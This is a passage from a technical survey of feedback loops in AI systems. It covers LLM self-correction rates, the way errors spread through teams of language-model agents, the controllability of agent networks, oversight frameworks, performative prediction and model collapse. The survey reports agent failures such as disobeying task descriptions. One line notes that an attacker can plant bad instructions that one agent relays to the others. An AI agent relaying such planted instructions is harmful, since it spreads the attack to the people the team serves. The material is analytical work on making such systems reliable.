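|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.19 | 17.4% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.04 | 79.5% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 0.21 | 0.01 | 85.8% | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.05 | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87% |

When they revise their answers, the two Llama models correct the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger model changes far fewer right answers to wrong ones. Yet revision raises the smaller model's accuracy and lowers the larger model's, because the larger model starts above the accuracy it would settle at after many rounds of revision.

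Self-correction is harder for better models. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a model that starts at 75% accuracy gains from a revision only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than three times the share of right answers it breaks. For a model that starts at 95%, it must be more than 19 times. Reitich also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the review must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones.

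### Where the two-state model fails

The model tracks only whether an answer is right or wrong, but a slip in arithmetic is easier to repair than a misunderstanding of the question. Suppose all answers start wrong, half have a 0.6 probability of being repaired at each revision, the other half can never be repaired, and right answers stay right. The first revision repairs 30% of the answers, so an analyst would estimate r = 0.3 and predict an eventual accuracy of 100%. Accuracy is actually 30%, 42% and 46.8% after the first three revisions, and it never exceeds 50%.

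Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates over several rounds for Llama3-8B, but other experiments suggest that later rounds correct fewer errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and then stalled. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round without introducing new ones, it would have corrected 49% after three rounds. GPT-3.5 continued to improve and reached 68%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer calculation mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are in the reasoning. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), passes after the first revision added almost no new information.

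Reitich tested the assumption directly on a chain of two different revisions. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps approximated the measured result of both steps well on average, but in one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points.

The rates also depend on the revision instruction. Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and instructions that pressed the model to change its answer lowered it more than a neutral one did.

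The effect of giving one model another model's text depends on which model supplies it. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of 357 working programs without material from Mistral and 100 with it.

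### Adding information from outside

The surest way to improve such a loop is to lower b. If a perfect checker protects every right answer, b is 0, and the two-state model predicts that accuracy will approach 100% as long as r is positive. In practice, program tests come closest to such a checker. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reliable feedback from running the code can make self-correction effective, while revision without it can break programs that already pass their tests.

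A faulty test is a disturbance inside the loop because it prompts the model to change correct code. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a system that discards tests derived from reference programs with a reliability score below 0.95. Unlike some of the other methods compared, the system avoided an early fall in accuracy over repeated corrections.

A model told that its answer is wrong may still fail to correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested five models on four-choice questions and told them whether their first answer was correct. This feedback improved accuracy over unaided reflection by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o, although guessing randomly among the other three choices would correct a third of the errors on average.

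A program can also restrict when the model revises, or undo a bad revision. *CyberCorrect* (2026) combines an error detector with rollback and a stopping rule, after finding that 22.7% of corrections in a simple retry loop made the output worse. The paper uses terms from control theory but does not prove stability.

Zhang trained a program to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On the causal-reasoning test, however, the program left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have given 83.7%. Zhang describes the selection results as exploratory.

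## Teams of language-model agents

In a team of three or more agents, an error can spread along several paths at once, but an agent that receives the error may also receive a correct answer to compare it with. Who sends messages to whom partly determines which of these happens.

### Common arrangements and the path of an error

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a team independent if its workers exchange no messages and send only their results to an aggregator, which combines them. Errors cannot spread between workers, but workers also cannot notice each other's mistakes. Suppose each of n workers does a different part of a job and gets it wrong with probability p, independently of the others. If one wrong part spoils the job, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, so the team fails at most n times as often as one worker,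 as *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) notes. With four workers and p = 0.1, the team fails about 34% of the time.

If all the workers answer the same question, a vote can remove errors. Assuming independent errors, three workers that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes, which makes the vote less useful.

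A central coordinator hands out the work and can catch errors in the results before combining them. If it catches three quarters of the wrong parts in the four-worker example, the failure rate drops from 34% to about 10%. However, a mistake in the coordinator's plan reaches every worker.

In a chain, each agent builds on the previous agent's result. An early error reaches every later agent unless one of them corrects it, and they have no other version to compare it with. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain that gave a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. It also describes a case where agents criticised each other's forecasts until the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. This can happen in an all-to-all arrangement, where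 every agent reads every other agent's messages. More agents can then object to a wrong claim, but the claim can also mislead more of them.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for an error to spread through a network of agents. Let β be the rate at which an agent adopts the error from one affected colleague per round, and δ the rate at which affected agents drop it. The matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. While few agents hold the error, their number changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so the error spreads if βρ(A) > δ.

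For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if everyone reads everyone, 2 if a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 in a one-way chain. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the error grows in the all-to-all team, where βρ(A) = 0.4 exceeds δ, and dies out in the team with a coordinator, where βρ(A) is only 0.2. In the chain, the error can still travel from the first agent to the last, but it cannot return to earlier agents and multiply.

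In the paper's experiments, errors quickly spread throughout teams with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The model reproduces both patterns with parameters fitted to each arrangement, so the number of links alone is not enough to predict how fast an error will spread. An attacker can also use the same links by planting bad instructions that one agent passes on to the others.

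### Failures in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied traces from seven popular systems, which record everything the agents wrote and did. Six experts helped annotate the traces, and this work identified 14 types of failure. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers then used a language model to help label a larger collection of 1,642 traces.

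| Group of failures | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking of the result | 24% | Incorrect check (9.1%), missing or incomplete check (8.2%) |

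Only about a third of the failures are classified as problems of interaction between agents. The most common of these, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can also occur in a single agent.

The traces came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and a common failure is not necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to newer models. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect checks were much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For Kimi K2, incorrect checks appeared in 83% of failed runs and 43% of successful ones.

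Other researchers classify failures differently. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 narrow ones. Random samples of 50 runs included every broad category, but some rare narrow ones, such as poor information sharing, appeared only in much larger samples. This shows that the broad categories are common, but it doesn't show that other researchers would have chosen the same ones. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of Cemri and colleagues' types, such as a lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context. New types arise instead, such as no agent discovering that another has the ability the team needs.

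Automatic labelling adds further uncertainty. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judge models received the same answers and definitions of failure, but assigned different causes to some of the same failed runs.

### How much an arrangement amplifies errors

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. One kind, the hybrid team, had a coordinator, but its workers also sent some messages directly to each other. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, with six task sets ranging from financial analysis to software repair. All arrangements had the same instructions, tools and total number of tokens, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than the single agent.

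| Arrangement | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | "Trace-level" error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent, from average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| All-to-all | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

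The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails more than half of the time. The figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that independent teams, whose workers have nothing to coordinate, had no coordination failures.

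Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates, shown in the table, imply a smaller effect for every arrangement except the independent one. In a separate count of factual errors, independent teams made 4.6% more than a single agent, while teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer on average. A coordinator helped most by reducing omissions, in which agents overlooked something established earlier. The omission rate was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% with a coordinator. Letting workers also message each other directly, as in hybrid teams, raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% with a coordinator alone to 12.4%.

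Error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success in a regression that included the other measurements. This is not strong evidence that amplification is unimportant, because each arrangement has only one value for each measurement, and five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of so many measurements.

Performance depended more on the task than on the average differences between arrangements. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent, because several workers could study filings, news and operations in parallel. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A typical task there required three steps in sequence. The coordinator divided it into separate subtasks for research, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the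 crafting was necessary.

The most robust finding was that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to reduce performance. The study's models are now about a year old, and tests on newer ones covered only one of the six task sets. However, a limit of this kind would affect more tasks as single agents improve.

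### Inserting faulty agents and faulty messages

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) inserted an error on purpose to isolate its effect, which comparisons of ordinary runs cannot do. They used six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote one agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly.

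On scales from 0 to 100, performance fell by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in chains. The drop was 22.6 points in programming but only 4.7 in translation. The arrangements are hard to compare because one of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only programming, where losses were largest, while both hierarchical teams did all four kinds of task. The hierarchical teams also had an agent at the top that saw several versions of the same answer, so their advantage may come from duplicated work rather than from the hierarchy.

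Two remedies, a reviewer that corrected messages and an instruction to challenge other agents, recovered up to 96.4% of the loss in the more vulnerable teams. In some debates, the inserted errors improved the result by up to 12.1%.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturbed the messages between agents instead of the agents themselves and got a different ranking of team structures. They dropped, delayed or corrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchical teams.

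Almost all of this advantage arose at one stage, where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. When that message was lost, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others. When the disturbance came earlier, the difference was below 0.7 points. In flat teams, the evidence could also reach the final agent by another path. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which hierarchical teams gave the final agent several answers, whereas the new hierarchical teams apparently gave it only one route to the evidence. Whether a team is hierarchical or flat is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands errors. It is more useful for a designer to check whether the final agent can recover the right information when any one other agent or message fails.

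Changing a team to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of its failures, while changing the language model fixed at most 4.5%. About a fifth of the failures occurred without any immediate signal. This share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked like a normal message.

*ResMAS* (2026) finds that teams with more agents and more links withstand random agent failures better. This result may not hold when an agent makes a convincing but wrong claim, because each additional link gives the claim another way to spread.

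### Unreliable colleagues and newer models

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a bad message depends heavily on the agent that receives it. The study tested 13 models on 1,000 decision problems in which a main agent had to gather facts from several other agents. The researchers made one agent unreliable whose information was necessary. Its first reply was about the wrong context (for example, a safety clearance for April instead of March), too vague, or missing. The main agent could always get the right information by asking again.

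| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Too vague | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

For most models, a missing reply did little damage because it was obvious, but a plausible answer to the wrong question did much more damage. GPT-5.6 Sol asked no corrective questions in over half of its runs with such an answer. It could clearly solve the problem, so a test with reliable teammates would have missed this weakness.

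*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models make such cascades worse because they produce more persuasive explanations and defer to each other more readily. The results for unreliable colleagues do not support this as a general rule. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 9% of the problems after a reply about the wrong context. But strong models did not reliably correct the error. Those that scored above 96% with reliable colleagues scored between 35% and 91% after such a reply.

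### From single agents to the whole team

It should be possible to predict what a team will do from measurements of how each agent responds to an error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same task with and without an inserted error and measured how much the content of each agent's input and output changed. From these paired runs they estimated each agent's response, which works like an average gain.

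Suppose the planner passes on 0.8 of a change in its input, and two workers pass on 0.5 and 0.3 of a change in theirs. If the final agent adds up what it receives, the team passes on 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64 of the original change. Yu and colleagues use matrices in this calculation to track several kinds of error separately, such as factual errors and irrelevant content. They treat each round of feedback as a separate step, so the calculation covers a fixed number of rounds and does not show whether a longer exchange would be stable.

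With three Qwen models and six arrangements, the predicted and measured responses had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means both rank the conditions in the same order. A regression that predicted the final result directly reached 0.47. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. However, the responses are averages, and the small-gain theorem requires a worst-case bound.

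A team's forecasts can also be inconsistent when each member's forecasts are consistent. Suppose one agent gives the two candidates in an election 60% and 40%, and another gives each 50%. Each agent's forecast adds up to 100%, but a team that takes the first candidate's chance from the first agent and the second candidate's from the second ends up with 110%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it occurred in 97.8% of cases, though it was on average 39% smaller than with weaker models. Reconciling the whole set of forecasts still made them more accurate.

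### How many agents an operator must address

The experiments show how much one faulty agent can disrupt a team. Controlling a team is more demanding because the operator must be able to bring all the agents to chosen states. Kalman's rank test can determine whether this is possible in a linear network, but it requires the exact strength of every link.

Checking a network for structural controllability requires only a list of its links. Lin proved in 1974 that if a linear network is controllable for one choice of nonzero link strengths, it is controllable for almost every choice. Strengths drawn at random from a continuous range would make such a network uncontrollable with probability zero.

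Liu, Slotine and Barabási used this idea in 2011 to count driver nodes, the nodes that need their own independent inputs. Their method, which *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, looks for a maximum matching. This is the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node is matched if one of these links ends there, and every unmatched node needs an input. *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics* (2011) gives the resulting formula for N nodes, of which N_M are matched:

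N_D = max(N − N_M, 1).

In a chain of five agents, all four links can belong to the matching because no two links start at the same agent or end at the same agent. Only the first agent is unmatched, so the chain needs one driver. If a coordinator sends messages to four workers, all four links start at the coordinator, so the matching can contain only one of them. The coordinator and three workers remain unmatched, so this team needs four drivers.

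| Five agents | Matched agents | Drivers by matching | Where a single input must enter if agents have their own dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 4 | 1 | The first agent |
| Coordinator that sends to four workers | 1 | 4 | The coordinator |
| Coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers | 2 | 3 | Any agent |
| Four independent workers that send to an aggregator | 1 | 4 | All four workers |
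| All-to-all | 5 | 1 | Any agent |

The last column comes from an objection by Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. The matching count assumes that a node's state stays the same when no signal arrives. Most real components change by themselves, for instance because a neuron's activity returns to its resting level. To see why this matters, let x0 be the coordinator's state and x1 and x2 the states of two workers:

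dx1/dt = −p1 x1 + a1 x0
dx2/dt = −p2 x2 + a2 x0.

The constants a1 and a2 are the strengths of the links, and p1 and p2 are the rates at which the workers' states decay. If both rates are zero, the coordinator cannot change the combination a2 x1 − a1 x2 because its effects on the two terms cancel, so the workers need separate inputs. If the rates differ, the effects of earlier signals fade faster in one worker than in the other, and the operator can time the signals to move the two workers to different states.

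In the matching method, a node's own dynamics count as a link from the node to itself. These links alone match every node, so any network needs only one independent input. That input may still have to enter at many nodes, so *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes, the nodes that receive a signal. A network of n nodes can have one driver node and n driven nodes. Cowan and colleagues show that the input only has to reach a smallest set of nodes from which links lead to all the others.

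Exactly identical workers are an exception. If p1 and p2 both equal p, the combination a2 x1 − a1 x2 shrinks at rate p and the operator cannot influence it, even if the links have different strengths. This is the same problem as with identical components under one input. The theorem still holds because it allows for rare exceptions, including equal rates, and Cowan and colleagues chose different rates for different nodes in their proof. But a company that starts four copies of the same model is not drawing their dynamics at random, so equal rates may be usual in agent teams.

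Cowan and colleagues do not conclude that one input is enough in practice. They think it matters more how close a network is to being uncontrollable, and the nearly identical pair in the first section was very close. They also accept that the original assumption may be reasonable if the operator acts much faster than the nodes change by themselves.

Teams of language-model agents violate several assumptions behind both counts. The matching results apply to linear dynamics, as *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) notes, but the effect of a message between agents is not proportional to anything the operator can set. The links are not fixed either, because a planner can decide during the job which agents to ask, and some systems create new agents as they run.

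The equations also represent the coordinator by a single number, which every worker receives, but a real coordinator can send each worker a different message. An operator who talks only to the coordinator might therefore steer all four workers, whatever the matching count. This works only if the coordinator passes the instructions on faithfully, which a diagram of the links does not show.

### Designs borrowed from process control

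Engineers who run chemical plants often give each controller one variable to keep near a target and fix in advance which controller has priority, rather than trying to control everything at once. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, apply this method to language agents. Each agent controls one variable, given its target and its place in the order of priority. An orchestrator resolves conflicts with selectors, which pick the largest or smallest of the proposed values.

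Suppose the temperature agent in a barn requests fans at 30% and the humidity agent requests 50%. If more ventilation is safer, a selector that takes the maximum sets the fans to 50%. The agents do not negotiate, so a persuasive explanation from one of them does not change the result. When one variable can be controlled in several ways, another fixed rule determines when to switch between them.

Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on the ventilation of a dairy barn over a four-day scenario with mixed seasons. The agents ran every five minutes on a consumer graphics card, using a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They kept records that an operator can audit, with a written reason for each decision. The orchestrator was a set of fixed rules in one version and a slower-acting Claude model in another.

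The safety claim is that the orchestrator resolves every conflict between constraints in a fixed way, regardless of what the agents write. This determines which proposal wins, but all the proposals could still be bad. The claim is also harder to justify when the orchestrator is a language model, unless the final decision follows fixed rules. The test supports the design for a small process with measurable variables. Extending it to a team that writes software is still a proposal, since there is no sensor for whether a software design is sensible and no agreed rule for choosing between two designs.

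*The CASE Framework*, from August 2026, is broader and less tested. It applies a different discipline to each scale: control theory to single agents, the study of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to human oversight, and reliability engineering to large fleets. It proposes adjusting how much agents may do without approval according to how many bad decisions they have recently made. It also proposes expressing the requirement for oversight as an inequality, in which the variety of situations that people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from tools, must be at least as large as the variety of the agents' behaviour. The framework predicts that the easier it becomes to deploy agents automatically, the sooner their interactions will exceed what people can oversee.

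The evidence comes from three studies of public records. They classify 82% of documented failures as involving more than one of the four scales, find that none of 22 tools fully covers the interactions between agents, and place all 35 scored deployments in the lowest band of maturity. These results use the framework's own categories, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish. The results could show a gap in current practice, but the studies do not test whether companies that adopt the framework have fewer failures.

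### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has argued that deep-learning systems need more than traditional engineering because they are complex adaptive systems, with many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to each other. The behaviour of such a system is hard to predict from its parts, and feedback can counteract an intervention. For example, a highway built to reduce congestion may attract enough new drivers to make congestion worse.

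Steinhardt describes the limits of three standard engineering tools. Reliable parts can still form an unreliable whole if they respond to one another in unexpected ways. Modularity, the division of a system into separate units, is hard to maintain because the units adapt to each other, as the branches of the US government have done despite the separation of powers. Redundancy makes a system harder to analyse and less responsive to correction. He wants to supplement engineering with other measures, such as avoiding self-reinforcing feedback, using more diverse models, training models to have limited aims and not building certain systems.

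His argument is about neural networks and the people who use them, and he concedes that single artificial neurons are not adaptive agents. The members of an agent team are much closer to being adaptive agents, so his argument applies to them more directly.

One critic replied that the thesis is partly circular, since people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand and control. The critic also objected that the examples describe single attempts. City planners who see the new congestion can respond to it, and may learn what works after several attempts. On this view, feedback also makes control possible. The critic added that the failures of a modular government do not show that modularity is useless, because a less modular one might have failed more often.

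The experiments in this section partly support both sides. Forecasters that are each coherent can be incoherent as a group, which is the problem Steinhardt describes. But redundancy helped greatly when it gave the final agent a second route to the evidence, and adding a reviewer, an ordinary engineering remedy, recovered most of the loss from faulty agents. Evidence for diversity is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' web-research experiments, mixing models under a coordinator lowered the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points compared with using the stronger model alone, while mixing them in all-to-all teams raised it by 2.0 points. These are measures of performance, however, and Steinhardt's main argument for diversity is that different models are less likely to share an unwanted goal.

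Steinhardt recommends training models under high-quality oversight from the start. Another reader was more pessimistic, replying that no such oversight exists once a model is more capable than its overseers. A third reader suggested that interpretability research might identify modules with known purposes. Engineers could then test the modules separately and treat safety as a control problem, with constraints on how they interact. That reader thought this would require much better interpretability than exists today and would not be sufficient by itself.

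## Models retrained on data they have shaped

A feedback loop can also change a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A company deploys a model, people respond to it, and the company trains the next model on data that include their responses. One cycle can take months, while the loops in the last two sections leave the weights unchanged and can run in minutes.

For example, a bank charges loan applicants more interest if its model predicts that they will default. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the next model learns from the resulting defaults. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

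### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this loop a mathematical framework. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the distribution of data that results from deploying the current model. A model is performatively stable if this retraining gives the same model again.

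Whether retraining leads to a stable model depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity (ε):** if two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must shift the data of one distribution to obtain the other.
- **Smoothness (β):** the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
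- **Strong convexity (γ):** the loss curves upwards everywhere, and its slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance in the parameters.

Take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given parameters the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. The two retrained models sit where these slopes are zero. Moving the parameters by a distance x changes the slope by at least γx, so the retrained models are at most εβ/γ times d apart. If

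ε < γ/β,

this factor is below 1 and retraining is a contraction. It therefore approaches a single stable model from any start.

Suppose a model predicts how far demand for a product will be from its usual level, and the average outcome is 1 + (e × prediction). *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) also uses this response. A high forecast attracts buyers if e is positive and puts them off if e is negative, as a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1. Each retraining sets the new prediction to the average outcome under the old one.

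| e | Predictions, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Converges to 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows without bound; no stable point exists |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without bound |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings ever wider |

The last two cases have stable points, at −5 for e = 1.2 and about 0.45 for e = −1.2, but retraining moves away from them. For e = −1.2, smaller steps solve the problem. If the company moves the prediction only halfway to the new average each time, the prediction goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and settles. For e = 1.2, smaller steps only slow the growth. The convergence condition, like the small-gain theorem, does not depend on this difference in sign.

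A loop that meets the condition can still settle slowly. With e = 0.99, the stable point is 100, and halving the distance to it takes 69 retrainings, or almost six years for a company that retrains every month.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in the parameters, and so has no curvature, the model can jump between two extremes forever even if it barely affects the data. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so their convergence theorem does not apply to it directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses, but makes a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

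Retraining can also fail to settle when the outcome jumps at a cut-off. If the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0, and no prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because many decision-makers act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

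The framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails when people gradually learn how a model works. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they used a formula to simulate how applicants changed their behaviour, so the test does not measure how sensitive real borrowers are to the model.

### A stable model can be a bad one

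Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. Such a model need not be stable. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 76.7%, which equals the chance of heads that it produces. A forecast of 90% produces a chance of only 80%, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 instead of 0.179) because it makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the forecast's own error.

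Retraining can even lead to the worst model available. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a loss with β = γ = 1 and data with a sensitivity of 0.75, so the convergence condition holds. Each retraining multiplies the parameter θ by 0.75, so θ approaches the stable point, 0. But the company's actual loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. If θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the loss is lowest at the two ends of the range.

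Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models cannot be far apart, but their bound in this example is 1.5, more than the actual distance of 1, so it rules nothing out. Miller and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on the data, the experienced loss is convex, and therefore easier to minimise directly, if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. Between the two limits, retraining converges but may converge to a model that is not optimal.

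Both notions measure only prediction error. If a bank's high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted, its model can be stable and very accurate and still harm its customers.

### Models trained on their own output

Generative models can also shape their own training data, because the text and images they produce end up on the internet. If a model learns only from its predecessor's output, the sensitivity is exactly at the critical value, because the new model learns to reproduce the old one. In the table's terms, the average outcome equals the prediction. Every model is then stable in principle, and nothing corrects the small random errors from each round of training.

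The best-known account of the consequences is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits them with the first formal statement of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to something that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variety. Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error: a limited number of samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures.

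Rare cases can disappear even if the model has no fault. If an event makes up one in 1,000 items and each generation draws a sample of 1,000 items, the event has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's frequencies can never produce it again. Over many generations, events disappear one by one until only one is left.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous generation's curve, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate of the variance is right on average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors tends to shrink. For instance, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance.

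In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model had a perplexity of 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original data, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

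When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain all of the difference, but later work supports the conclusion that original data help.

### Keeping the original data

Including real data in every training set makes a model's deviation from the real distribution shrink with each round of retraining. Suppose a share w of each training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model. If training reproduces this mixture, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − w. With w = 0.1, the deviation falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which treats language-model training as a case of performative prediction, likewise concludes that a relatively small amount of real data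 stabilises training even when synthetic data are abundant.

However, bounded errors are not always small. If every round adds an independent random error, the variance of the accumulated error grows to about 5.3 times that of a single round's error when w = 0.1. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), image-type models given 10% fresh data in each round still drifted visibly from the original distribution.

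Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if developers never delete anything, so that each generation trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models. For linear regression, they compared this with replacing the data each time. If the first model has an expected squared error of E, the nth has

nE with replacement, and (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E with accumulation.

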